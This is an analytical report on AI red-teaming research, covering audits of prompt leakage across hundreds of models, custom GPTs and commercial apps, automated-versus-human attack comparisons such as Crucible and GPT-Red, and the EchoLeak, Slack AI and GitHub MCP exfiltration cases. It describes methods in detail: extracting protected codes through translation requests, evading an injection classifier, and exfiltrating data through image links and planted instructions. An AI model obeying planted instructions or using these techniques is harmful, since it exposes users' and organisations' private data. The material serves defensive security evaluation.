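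The thesis's strongest evidence of leakage comes from ten canaries that Jannawar planted in restricted files. Four appeared in the chatbot's replies: two from personnel documents, one from financial records and one from executives' messages. In a related test, four of ten queries for restricted documents succeeded, and seven of ten succeeded in a refined second set. Ten queries per set are too few to rule out chance, but the refined set was based on what the first had revealed about that particular store, which a general-purpose list could not be.

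## Audits of many models and published applications

The experiments described so far covered about a dozen targets at most. An audit applies the same test to many more, which can show how widespread a weakness is. The result depends on how the auditors chose the targets, how hard they tried with each one and how they confirmed a leak.

### One secret, 363 models

For their audit, NEVAN, Zoppi Serpa and colleagues took their targets from OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies through a single connection. After removing duplicates and entries that don't support live chat, they had 363 models, and they finalized the list on 6 October 2026. The list ranges from the latest commercial models to small ones that hobbyists have adapted for role-play.

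Every model's system prompt contained the same canary, a 16-character code, and an instruction never to reveal it, even in a poem, a translation or a riddle. The attacker was OpenCode, an AI agent running on the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and a researcher steered it through a chat window.

The agent could reach the models only through a program on the researchers' side. This program added the system prompt to each message, passed everything to OpenRouter and logged the exchange. It then gave the agent a verdict and the model's reply with the code hidden. The code had to be hidden because all 363 models guarded the same one. The file that held the code had little protection beyond an instruction not to open it, so a researcher read the transcripts of every session and found no capture in which the agent had opened it.

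The agent obtained the code from 296 of the 363 models, or 82%. Another 50, which the paper lists as pending, answered its messages but never revealed the code. The researchers discarded the other 17 because they couldn't test them with text. Some produced only audio, for example, and others were no longer available. Without those 17, the rate is 296 of 346, or 86%. The agent also obtained the code from four models released after the list was fixed, for a total of 300.

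Each entry counts equally, however many people use it. Four entries are versions of GPT-4o, and some are routers that pass requests to another model. The 82% is therefore a share of OpenRouter's catalogue entries, and the share of real conversations that run on a leaky model could be quite different.

### Unequal effort and the role of language

Once a model had leaked, the agent moved on, so each new method faced only the models that had survived the earlier ones.

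| Stage | Models that first leaked |
|---|---|
| Asking for a French translation of the instructions | 116 |
| Other methods prepared in advance | 118 |
| Methods taken from the research literature | 2 |
| About 5.5 hours of unattended work by the agent | 59 |
| Attempts on the hardest models, steered by the researcher | 1 |

Most of these models leaked in reply to a single message, but the last stage took about 2,700 conversations and produced one leak, from Gemini 3.5 Flash. The audit did not repeat each method on each model, so it can't show how often any model would leak.

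Of the 300 captures, 170 involved a language other than English, and 119 of those involved French. These counts don't show that French is the best choice for an attacker, because the agent tried it first, when every easy target was still available. An English request might have worked on the same 116 models. A later request to reword the instructions in simpler English captured 67 models on which the French request had failed.

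The unattended stage provides better evidence that language matters. By then the remaining models had resisted several English methods, and 50 of the 59 new captures came from requests to translate, adapt or paraphrase the instructions in another language. Claude Sonnet 5 leaked in Sesotho and Claude Opus 4.7 in Pangasinan, a language of the Philippines. One possible reason is that developers mostly use English examples when training models to refuse such requests, though NEVAN didn't test this. However, another 544 conversations of this kind with the hardest models produced no captures.

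### What a capture shows

Zoppi Serpa and colleagues conclude from a capture that the model can reveal a secret its system prompt tells it to protect, and that at least once it gave a user's request priority over that prompt. They do not infer that it would reveal a customer's card number, that a related model would leak, or that it would produce harmful content.

The first conclusion follows from the exact match. The second doesn't fit several of the replies printed in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 identified the request as manipulation and refused to reveal the code, but quoted it while explaining why. GPT-5 nano also named the code in its refusal. Neither model put the user's request first, so training a model to rank instructions correctly may not stop it from quoting a secret as it refuses. A filter that searches replies for the code would catch both cases.

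One of the prepared methods, which accounts for 21 captures, asks the model to fill in a form with every value in capitals. In the printed example, the code appears only in capitals. A search for the original mixed-case string would miss it, and the paper doesn't explain why it counted as a capture. Without those 21 captures, the rate would be 76%. An attacker would still have learned nearly everything, since the code has 14 letters and there are only 2¹⁴, or 16,384, ways to restore their case.

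A planted code gives stronger evidence of a leak than most audits have. *Just Ask* reports that its attacker extracted system prompts from all 41 models tested, but the paper judged success by how well repeated extractions agreed, which is a weaker test than an exact match. Only 32 of the 41 models have a score for agreement between different extraction methods.

### The newest models

The full list of results shows a clear difference between recent models and slightly older ones from the same companies.

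| Developer | Leaked the code | Pending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | GPT-5, GPT-5.5, and all GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models listed |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash |
| xAI | Grok 4.3, Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6, Grok 4.7 |

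These four companies made 37 of the 50 pending models. The kinds of request that had worked on most of the catalogue failed on all 50, so the newest models are probably harder to attack in this way. The headline figure of "eight in ten" does not show this difference.

A pending model isn't necessarily resistant, because the agent ran on one fairly inexpensive model, used mostly single messages and needed a person to suggest new directions. Some of the results also look like luck. GPT-5 is pending although three of its successors leaked, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro is pending although a variant called Ultraspeed leaked in Ndebele. The agent may have found the right wording for the models that leaked but not for the pending ones.

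MiMo-V2.6-Pro also gave away information by refusing. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues asked it to repeat lists of random three-character strings. It repeated all 20 lists that contained no part of the code, but refused 8 of 20 when they added the code's first three characters. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused 10 of 20, while Gemini 3.8 Flash repeated every list. An attacker might use such refusals to work out a code piece by piece without the model printing it. The researchers already knew the code and didn't try to reconstruct it this way, so they haven't shown that such an attack would succeed. An evaluator that looks only for the exact code would record each of these refusals as safe.

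### Custom GPTs

Custom GPTs are closer to Larkfield's assistant than the NEVAN targets were, since those were bare models with an artificial prompt. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that people configure with their own instructions, files and connections to other services, then publish in OpenAI's GPT Store. *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* (2023), an early study, found that most of the custom GPTs it tested would reveal both their system prompts and their uploaded files.

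The largest study is *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* by Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025). The researchers drew a random 5% sample from a public dataset of about 349,000 custom GPTs and removed those that no longer existed, which left 14,904. They used browser automation software to send prepared attack prompts, including one designed to extract the instructions, and recorded each result as vulnerable or not. The abstract gives a system prompt leakage rate of 92.2%, while the body of the paper gives 92.9%.

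Other authors, including Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, repeat this as 92.2% of 14,904 GPTs. But Ogundoyin and colleagues' counts for their nine categories add up to 4,318 leaking GPTs, and their percentages imply a total of about 4,650. Most of the sample belonged to two catch-all categories, "None" and "Other", and the analysis covers only 200 GPTs from each. Since 4,318 of 4,650 is 92.9%, the figure in the body of the paper appears to be correct. The smaller total hardly affects the conclusion, because those two categories leaked at about the same rate as the rest, and 4,650 GPTs are plenty for an estimate of this kind.

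The researchers had no copies of the real instructions to compare with the replies, so their count may include invented instructions. This is a bigger problem than the sample size. The high rate is still believable, because an earlier study by a separate team, cited by Ogundoyin and colleagues, tested more than 7,000 GPTs and found nearly 90% open to the same kind of leak.

The custom GPT study also doesn't report how many creators asked for confidentiality, whereas every NEVAN model had an explicit order to protect its code. Reciting instructions is hardly a failure if the GPT was never told to keep them secret. None of the eight standard ChatGPT models in the study leaked its system prompt, which Ogundoyin and colleagues take as a sign that customisation weakens security. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI protects its own instructions and many creators never tried to protect theirs.

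Protected GPTs leak too, though perhaps less often. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues describe a study by Yang and colleagues (2025) that recovered the prompts of 52 out of 100 popular GPTs despite their protections. One of the recovered prompts, from an app called Math, included a hidden feature that the developer confirmed was real. *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (2025) also sampled popular GPTs, choosing the top-ranked ones in each category. Popular GPTs aren't typical of the store, so neither sample can substitute for the random one.

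### HouYi and 36 commercial applications

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*, tested products that companies had built around a model, such as writing assistants and business tools. They first tried known injection attacks on ten of these products, and the attacks partly worked on only two. Some applications treated the user's message as data to analyse instead of a question to answer. Others accepted only certain formats, or timed out if a reply was too slow.

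The researchers then built HouYi, an automated attack tool that adapts to each application. It first sends ordinary questions and uses a language model to infer the application's purpose and format from the answers. It then writes an attack in three parts: normal-looking input, a passage that separates this input from what follows, and the attacker's request. If the attack fails, HouYi revises the first two parts and tries again. It succeeded on eight of the original ten applications.

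In the full test, Liu and colleagues chose 36 applications from a single online directory, gave HouYi five goals and ran each attack five times. They checked the results by hand and found 31 of the applications (86%) vulnerable. The developers of ten of these, including Notion, which had more than 20 million users, confirmed the findings.

The 86% rate is for prompt injection, and the five goals included writing a sorting program and drafting a promotional email. Some of these goals were weak tests. Liu and colleagues had argued in the pilot that a general chatbot is working as intended when it answers an unrelated question, yet the full test counts both of the pilot's chatbots as vulnerable on such tasks.

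HouYi obtained what looked like a system prompt from 13 of the 36 applications (36%). The results don't show whether the other applications protected their prompts or had no conventional prompt to leak. Liu and colleagues warn that a model may invent the text it prints, so some of the 13 prompts may not be real. Developers of nine of the 13 applications confirmed a vulnerability, and the developers of one of these, the writing assistant Writesonic, specifically confirmed that its prompt had leaked.

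The three studies differ enough that their rates can't be ranked against one another:

| | NEVAN | Custom GPTs | HouYi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 363 models | About 4,650 GPTs | 36 commercial applications |
| Selection | One service's whole catalogue, without duplicates | Random sample, with two categories cut to 200 each | Available, documented products from one directory |
| Effort | From one message to dozens of conversations | One prepared prompt for leakage | Attack adapted to each application |
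| Told to keep the secret? | Always | Not reported | Not reported |
| Confirmation | Exact match with a known code | Yes-or-no verdict on the reply | Checked by hand, with ten developers confirming |
| Prompt or code leaked | 82% | 93% | 36% |

The lower figure for HouYi comes from a small group of products in 2023, some of which may have had no prompt, so it doesn't show that commercial applications were safer.

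### Public collections of extracted prompts

According to Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, GitHub collections of extracted prompts cover products such as Cursor, Devin and Replit and include descriptions of the products' tools. One or more of these collections had over 137,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, but stars don't show that anyone checked the contents.

A few such leaks are well confirmed. Microsoft, for instance, acknowledged that the prompt extracted from Bing Chat in 2023 was genuine. But outsiders usually can't tell whether an entry is invented, incomplete or out of date. Even if an entry is genuine, the model may not have revealed it. Someone could have found it in the application's web traffic, which is where Open WebUI exposed its prompts.

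The collections can't provide a leak rate either, because contributors post their successes and nobody records the products that didn't leak. They are reasonable evidence that prompts from well-known products do leak. They are much stronger evidence for the owner of a listed product, who can compare the entry with the original prompt in a minute.

### What a rate means for one owner

Suppose Larkfield's assistant runs on GPT-5.4. The 82% figure is the share of models that leaked, not the assistant's chance of leaking. Larkfield can learn more from the result for its own model, which revealed the code when the agent asked it to paraphrase its instructions in Chinese. Larkfield can test its assistant for this specific weakness, but the result doesn't show how often the request would work, or whether it would work against Larkfield's longer prompt.

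If the assistant ran on Claude Opus 5.5 instead, the lookup would be mildly reassuring, but its result would go out of date as soon as the provider changed the model or someone published a better attack.

The application can make leaks more or less likely. An output filter might block the Chinese reply, while the document store and order tools could leak in ways that none of these three audits tested. A scan of the whole assistant, with canaries in place and each request repeated, would provide evidence about Larkfield that a survey of other companies' systems can't.

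Rates across models are more useful before an owner has chosen a model, or when the vendor won't say which one it uses. For example, Larkfield might buy a ready-made assistant from a vendor that promises its prompt will stay secret. Of 346 testable models, 296 leaked a code they were told to protect, so Larkfield has good reason to ask what protects the prompt besides the model's instructions.

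## Automated and human testers compared

In the NEVAN audit, a researcher steered the attacking agent, so the results don't show what either could have done alone. Studies that directly compare automated and manual testing tend to report a large advantage for automation, but the automated side often had more attempts or an easier test to pass, which may explain some of the difference.

### The Crucible challenges

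The security company Dreadnode runs Crucible, a free website of hacking puzzles. In many of its language-model challenges, the player has to make a model reveal a "flag", a secret string that the model is instructed to protect. Players can type messages into a chat window or send them with a program, for which Dreadnode supplies sample code. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. Most of the targets were models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral 8x7B, which are long out of date.

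Only 1.97% of attempts succeeded, but users could keep trying. The main comparison therefore treats one user's whole effort on one challenge as a single case:

| How the user worked | Cases | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Manually | About 6,280 | 47.6% |
| With any automation | 347 | 69.5% |
| Automation only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Both automated and manual | 187 | 63.1% |

Crucible verifies each solution with a signed code, so an invented secret can't count as a success. The abstract's statement that 5.2% of users automated their attacks is less reliable, because that figure matches the share of cases (347 of about 6,630) rather than the share of users.

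"Automation" here means a program that the user wrote or adapted, and more than half of the 347 cases also included manual work. The study therefore compares people who used software with people who didn't, rather than comparing human testers with a platform such as garak.

Mulla and colleagues recommend combining human creativity with automated execution. That may be good advice, but their results don't establish it. The mixed cases had a lower success rate than the purely automated ones, possibly because some users tried a second approach only after the first had failed.

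### Results for hidden secrets

In 13 of the challenges, the secret was in the model's prompt, in other protected text or in a connected database. The last column below is an estimate from the paper's rounded percentages.

| Challenge | Location of the secret | Manual | Any automation | Users who automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bear4 | System prompt | 84% | 95% | 39 |
| whatistheflag | System prompt | 71% | 100% | 20 |
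| whatistheflag2 | System prompt | 71% | 94% | 17 |
| whatistheflag3 | System prompt | 51% | 50% | 14 |
| whatistheflag4 | System prompt | 47% | 71% | 14 |
| whatistheflag5 | System prompt | 46% | 75% | 8 |
| whatistheflag6 | System prompt | 43% | 75% | 8 |
| extractor | Protected knowledge | 33% | 27% | 15 |
| squeeze1 | Text too long to output in full | 75% | 88% | 8 |
| squeeze2 | Text too long to output in full | 57% | 50% | 6 |
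| squeeze3 | Text too long to output in full | 9% | 0% | 2 |
| librarian | Database | 41% | 25% | 4 |
| popcorn | Database | 0% | 50% | 22 |

Users who automated their attacks did better than manual users on eight of the 13 challenges. Across the seven challenges with the secret in the system prompt, they succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with about 66% for manual users.

Manual users had the higher success rate on only the other five of the 30 challenges. But so few people automated those five that one more automated success in each would have closed the gap. For popcorn, the manual sample was the small one, and its 0% success rate comes from only four people.

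Two of the paper's examples show how the methods differ. In the popcorn challenge, the model could query a database that contained a private table. One session that the researchers classed as automated made 614 attempts. The last one misspelt the table's name and worked: the model refused the request but listed the table's contents in the same reply. In a whatistheflag challenge, a manual user got the flag in 12 attempts by presenting the request as a guessing game.

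### More attempts or better ones

Mulla and colleagues report an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session. These figures can't be averages per session, because the study's 868 automated sessions would then contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the dataset's total. They fit almost exactly as averages per case, since 347 automated cases with 472.5 attempts each and 6,280 manual cases with 8.0 each give a total of about 214,200.

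On that reading, the cases with automation accounted for about three-quarters of all attempts, with one challenge solved for every 680 attempts. Manual users solved one for every 17. This suggests that automation succeeded through volume. If each attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of working, at least one of eight attempts would succeed 1.6% of the time, and at least one of 472 would succeed 61% of the time. The difference in success rates doesn't prove that people write better attacks, because a program can keep attacking a hard challenge long after most people would give up, and one user submitted 37,698 attempts.

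The way the researchers labelled sessions adds to this effect. Their starting rules classed a session as manual if it had ten or fewer requests, and as automated if it had more than 1,000 requests or more than 40 within a minute. Someone who typed three messages and left would therefore count as a manual failure. A statistical classifier and two language models helped to sort the less obvious sessions. GPT-4o identified 881 sessions as automated and Claude 3.7 identified 580, so they disagreed on at least 301. Under the paper's rule, a session counted as automated if either model flagged it, so the final count should be at least 881, but it is 868.

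Users also chose whether to automate. People who can write an attack program probably have more experience than the average visitor, and 41.1% of all users never solved a challenge. But users who automated didn't just pick easier challenges. If manual users had attempted the challenges in the same proportions as automated users, their success rate would still have been about 48%.

Crucible's testers chose their own methods, so its results may reflect the skill and persistence of those who chose automation as well as any effect of automation itself. A fairer experiment would assign testers to a method at random and give them equal time. The results do show that hundreds of attempts often succeed where a handful fail. This matters to Larkfield because its engineers can run hundreds of attempts on a test site at little expense.

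### Which approach was faster

The paper also states that successful manual attempts were 5.2 times faster by median time, but the medians it gives are 11.6 minutes with automation and 1.5 minutes without, a ratio of 7.7.

Other timing figures are also inconsistent. The median for all users who solved a challenge is given as 22 minutes, which is higher than the medians of both groups that make up the total. This is mathematically impossible. For popcorn, the text compares an automated time of 82 minutes with a manual time of 167 minutes, but the table lists no manual solutions.

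Manual solutions may well have been quicker, but this wouldn't show that manual testing is quicker in general. Mulla and colleagues point out that someone who can solve a challenge in five minutes has no reason to write a program for it. The easiest successes therefore end up in the manual group. The times also include any breaks between a user's first message and the solution, so they don't measure time spent working.

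### GPT-Red and the human contestants

In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, an attacker model that it keeps for internal use. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in 84% of a set of indirect-injection scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained the automated attacker of the same name. The researchers started from GPT-5.5 and used reinforcement learning to train the attacker and several target models together. The attacker earned a reward for each valid injection, and the targets earned one for resisting it and finishing their original task. As the targets improved, the attacker had to find new methods. In early trials with only one target, the attacker often settled on a narrow range of attacks, so the researchers added more targets.

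The 84% and 13% figures come from scenarios in a competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe how 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by planting text in emails, code files and web pages that an AI agent would read. They made about 272,000 attempts to get 13 models to take harmful actions in 41 scenarios. OpenAI later ran GPT-Red on its own copy of the arena, under different conditions:

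| | Human contestants | GPT-Red |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 13 models with their names hidden | GPT-5.1 |
| Practice | Could see the agent's reply and try again before submitting | Could test attacks on the target and see its actions, judges' feedback and token probabilities |
| Success | Harmful action, which 34 of the 41 scenarios also required the agent to conceal | Harmful action, with no stated concealment rule |
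| Reported result | 13% | 84% |

The 13% can't be the share of scenarios that the contestants broke as a group, because Dziemian and colleagues report that people broke even the most resistant model in 35% of its scenarios. Their collection of successful attacks includes 109 that worked on GPT-5.1, with no more than nine from any scenario, so people must have broken GPT-5.1 in at least 13 scenarios. The 13% also can't be the share of all human attempts that succeeded, because no more than 8.5% of attempts succeeded against any model in the competition.

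Wallace and colleagues describe the results as average success rates and the human entries as attacks already written for these scenarios. The 13% may therefore be the average success rate of stored human attacks when OpenAI replayed them on GPT-5.1. If so, some of those attacks were probably written for other models, whereas GPT-Red could tailor each attack to GPT-5.1.

An average also doesn't show how well the best testers did. The 50 most active contestants accounted for about 88% of the activity. One person wrote 63 very similar attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. To compare GPT-Red with the whole group of contestants, OpenAI would need to count the scenarios in which at least one person succeeded against GPT-5.1.

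The concealment rule could also make a large difference. Among attacks that caused the harmful action in strongly resistant models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, only 24% to 46% also met the conditions on the agent's reply. If OpenAI judged GPT-Red on the action alone, applying the same standard to people could raise their success rate from 13% to between 26% and 52%. GPT-Red would probably still outperform the typical human attack, but by much less.

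*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of attacks on defended models, has a similar mismatch. Human contestants had to make an agent complete both the user's task and the attacker's, but the automated attacks only had to achieve the attacker's. The contest also paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge, which gave people a reason to spend time shortening an attack that already worked.

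The most useful control in OpenAI's comparison is GPT-5.5 without the special training. When it wrote a single attack with no access to the target, the attack worked about as well as the human attacks. It did much better when it could test and revise its attacks, and GPT-Red did better still. GPT-Red's result therefore comes partly from testing and revising attacks against the target and partly from its training.

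OpenAI used the first round of the competition, from late 2025, so GPT-Red has not been compared with the attacks that people developed later. Gray Swan, the company that runs the arena, held five more rounds between early 2026 and August, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

### GPT-Red and data leaks

OpenAI doesn't break down the 84% by type of harm. The figure isn't a leak rate, because the arena's scenarios include unwanted payments, destroyed files and other harmful actions as well as leaks of private data.

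OpenAI tested leaks separately with ten data-exfiltration tasks against Codex CLI, a coding agent running on GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 each made three runs through the tasks and could apply what they learned from one task to the next. They did about equally well on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red continued to make progress. No people took part, so the result shows the value of training an attacker but not whether a trained attacker finds more leaks than a human tester.

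In another example, GPT-Red found a secret four-digit PIN by repeatedly narrowing down the possibilities. The NEVAN researchers had suspected that a secret could be recovered piece by piece like this but hadn't tried it.

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a live system, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then got the real agent to reduce an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and sell it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. It did this by adding false information that made its message appear to come from an administrator. None of these attacks aimed to obtain secret data, but Larkfield would have the same problem if its order tools accepted a customer's claim to be staff.

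Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they trained GPT-Red less on images, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks. The arena also allowed the agent only one turn after it read the planted text. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an attack from an earlier Gray Swan competition that would not fit this format, in which a contestant persuaded a medical assistant over several messages to retrieve and disclose another patient's records. The risk that a Larkfield customer could obtain a neighbour's address is similar, and the 84% figure is little help in predicting which tester would find it first.

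### The claim of a 3.9-fold advantage

Wei, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Red-Teaming Framework for Large Language Model Security Assessment*, report that their tool found 3.9 times as many vulnerabilities as experts testing manually. The target was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and every method had the same query limit. A later, retitled version of the paper repeats the claim.

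| Method | All vulnerabilities | Data exfiltration |
|---|---|---|
| Three human experts | 12 | 2 |
| Random prompts | 5 | 1 |
| Stored templates | 18 | 3 |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier automated attacker | 23 | 4 |
| Wei and colleagues' tool | 47 | 7 |

The 3.9 is 47 divided by 12. The abstract calls it an improvement in "discovery rate", which the paper defines as vulnerabilities found per unit of time, but the calculation doesn't include time. An equal limit on queries also favours software unless the experts had time to use all their queries.

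The data exfiltration counts are too small to support a firm conclusion. If the experts and the tool were equally likely to make each of the nine discoveries, a split at least as uneven as seven to two would occur about 18% of the time.

It's also doubtful that all seven were leaks. In the paper's example of data exfiltration, the model produced realistic personal details that it had apparently made up. Wei and colleagues argue that such details could still mislead people or be misused. That is a reasonable concern, but the model didn't expose any real person's data.

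Two of the paper's tests ran the tool without the component that evolves new prompts from old ones. The setup appears to be the same in both, but one table lists 35 vulnerabilities and the other lists 42. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which is more than half the experts' total. The 3.9-fold claim is therefore weak evidence about automated testing in general, and even weaker evidence about information leaks.

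### Finding a new kind of leak

In all of these comparisons, the testers were told or given in advance what to look for. Crucible's designers hid the flags, the arena's organizers specified each harmful action, and Wei and colleagues chose six categories of vulnerability. The results can show which testers are better at reaching a known goal, but not which would notice a risk nobody has thought of.

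Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find scenarios or types of attack that GPT-Red misses, and that its result doesn't mean it is better than human testers in every respect.

Software can still discover new techniques for a goal that people have set. OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with a new class of attack in which the planted text imitates the target's own reasoning, so the target may treat the attacker's instruction as a conclusion it has already reached. But human contestants used the same idea in the arena, where it had the highest average success rate of any strategy that Dziemian and colleagues identified. It is unclear from the published accounts who used it first, so this example doesn't show whether people or software are more inventive.

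In 2024, OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* reported that automated attackers of the time tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce new attacks that didn't work. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red's attacks are much more varied, although they base this partly on their own reading of its output.

At Larkfield, discovering a new kind of leak might mean noticing the misfiled recall memo. An engineer who knows the business could spot the memo before sending any prompts, while an automated attacker might find it by chance and not recognise it as confidential.

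### Testing variations of a known leak

Once Larkfield knows the memo could leak, software is better suited than people to testing the many ways a customer might ask about it. The popcorn example took 614 attempts, which few people would have the patience to type. GPT-Red can also write programs that test many versions of an attack at once.

More attempts bring diminishing returns. Wei and colleagues' tool found 47 vulnerabilities with a limit of 1,000 prompts and 49 with a limit of 2,000. With no limit it found 52, but judging by its reported efficiency, this took about 4,700 prompts. At that point, a person who suggests a different goal may help find more vulnerabilities than another thousand variations would.

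People also help when automation gets stuck. They can read the failed attempts, notice that the target reacts differently to one topic and direct the attacker towards it. The researcher did roughly this in the last stage of the NEVAN audit, though that long effort produced only one more leak.

### Judging the harm

An evaluator can report that a reply contains part of the system prompt, but Larkfield still has to judge whether the leaked part could do any harm.

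Microsoft's AI Red Team argued for human involvement in a 2025 report on its tests of more than 100 generative AI products. The team found automation useful for covering more risks but said that red-teaming also needs specialist knowledge, emotional intelligence and an understanding of different cultures. This argument is based on the team's experience rather than a controlled comparison. It fits leak testing well, because someone who doesn't work in a hospital may not realise that an appointment date and a clinic's name can reveal a patient's illness.

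Human review also catches scoring mistakes. When OpenAI replayed the arena's stored human attacks against GPT-5.6, its evaluator scored one as successful, but a person who checked the reply found that the attack had failed, which reduced the number of successful attacks to zero.

OpenAI describes human testing as a critical part of its safety work and plans to continue it alongside GPT-Red. But it says that relying on people alone takes too long and produces too few examples for training. A company that hires outside testers also has to choose people with the right expertise, decide how much access to give them and explain what it wants them to examine. It can then turn the problems they find into automated tests.

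### Retesting after a change

Software can repeat earlier attacks after a change more easily than human testers can, but an attack that fails on a retest may still work. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally broken, the attacks worked at least half the time, but not always. An attack that works half the time has a 50% chance of failing a single retest, but only about a 3% chance of failing five independent retests in a row.

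Repeating old attacks isn't enough to test a model. None of the stored human attacks worked on GPT-5.6, but new ones written by GPT-Red succeeded in just under 4% of attempts.

Even the 4% may understate what a different attacker could do. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, so the model may have become better at resisting GPT-Red in particular. OpenAI could check this by using human testers who have never seen GPT-Red's attacks, or an automated attacker that had no part in the training.

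## Leaks found in deployed products and how they were found

In the comparisons of human and automated testers, the organisers had chosen the goals and built the test environment. Researchers who look for leaks in a commercial product have to do both themselves, usually without knowing how the product works inside. In four published cases of such research, the attacker relied mainly on indirect injection, which means planting instructions in something the assistant would later read.

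### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their organisation's emails, files, SharePoint pages and Teams chats. Aim Labs, the research group of a security company, found that an outsider could steal data from Copilot by emailing an employee, and named the flaw EchoLeak. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes the attack, which had to get past several safeguards in turn.

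Microsoft screens incoming text with a classifier that detects prompt injections. Researchers worded an email as though its instructions were for the employee and never mentioned an AI, and the classifier let it through.

For the attack to work, Copilot then had to retrieve the email when the employee asked about something else. Search systems like Copilot's often split a long document into pieces and compare each piece with the question, so the researchers wrote a long email with sections on onboarding, leave and other workplace topics, and repeated the instructions in each. A question about any of these topics could bring the attacker's text into the model's input.

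The instructions told Copilot to take the most sensitive information in its input and add it to a web address on the attacker's server, so that opening the address would send the data there. Copilot removes external links from its answers, but its filter missed links written in some less common formats. The researchers then replaced the link with an image, because a browser loads images without waiting for a click.

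Microsoft had also limited the sites from which the browser could load images. The researchers searched the permitted sites for a service that would forward a request to an outside server. They found one in SharePoint that worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation from the attacker, and then one in Teams that needed no invitation. "Zero-click" here means that the employee doesn't have to click on anything, though they do have to ask Copilot a question that retrieves the email.

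Ravia calls the search through Microsoft's services tedious and mentions no automated attacker. The group did test whether random misspellings could help an email match more questions. The misspellings greatly changed the numbers that an OpenAI model produced when converting text for searching. But the researchers didn't know which model Copilot's search used, so they relied on the list of workplace topics instead.

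Aim Labs reported EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that enabled data exfiltration, in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10 and cites Microsoft as saying that nobody had exploited it. Willison (2025), commenting on Ravia's post, calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

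### Slack AI

Slack AI answers questions about the messages in a company's Slack workspace. It searches the user's private channels and all public channels, including those the user has never joined. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes how, in August 2024, one workspace member could use this search to steal another member's private messages.

In PromptArmor's demonstration, the victim has stored an access key in a private channel. The attacker creates a public channel with no other members and posts an instruction there. When the victim asks Slack AI for the key, its search retrieves both the key and the instruction. Slack AI follows the instruction and shows an error message with a link for logging in again. The link's address contains the key, so clicking the link sends the key to the attacker's server.

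The attack requires an account in the workspace, and a relevant question and a click from the victim. Slack AI had begun searching files on 14 August, so PromptArmor suspected, but hadn't tested, that an attacker without an account could hide instructions in a document that an employee later uploaded.

The victim would have had trouble tracing the leak because Slack AI cited only the private channel as its source, although the attacker's message had shaped the answer. In a related phishing demonstration, Slack AI did cite the attacker's message, so a tester couldn't rely on citations to show which messages had influenced a reply.

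Slack first told PromptArmor that the evidence was insufficient. It said the information in one video came from a public channel, which every member of the workspace can search. The attacker's message was in a public channel, but the key came from a private one. SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* reports that Slack announced a patch the day after PromptArmor published its findings. PromptArmor's account mentions no automated tool.

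### GitHub and the Model Context Protocol

GitHub stores software projects in public and private repositories. Developers can connect it to an AI agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving models access to outside tools. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how a stranger can use this connection to obtain data from a developer's private repositories.

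Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. An attacker posts one that contains instructions and waits for the owner to ask an agent to review the open issues. The agent follows the instructions, fetches data from the owner's private repositories and publishes it in a pull request, a proposed change that anyone can read. In a demonstration, an agent running on Claude 4 Opus published the names of a test user's private projects, his salary and his plan to move to South America.

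This is the only one of the four cases whose finders credit automation. Invariant Labs used its own security analyser, which looks for sequences of tool use that planted text could turn into a leak, and then built the demonstration with test repositories. The company doesn't say whether the analyser sent hostile inputs to an agent, as a red-teaming platform would, or only examined how the tools fitted together. Invariant Labs was promoting the analyser to customers, so its account is weak evidence of how much the software found alone.

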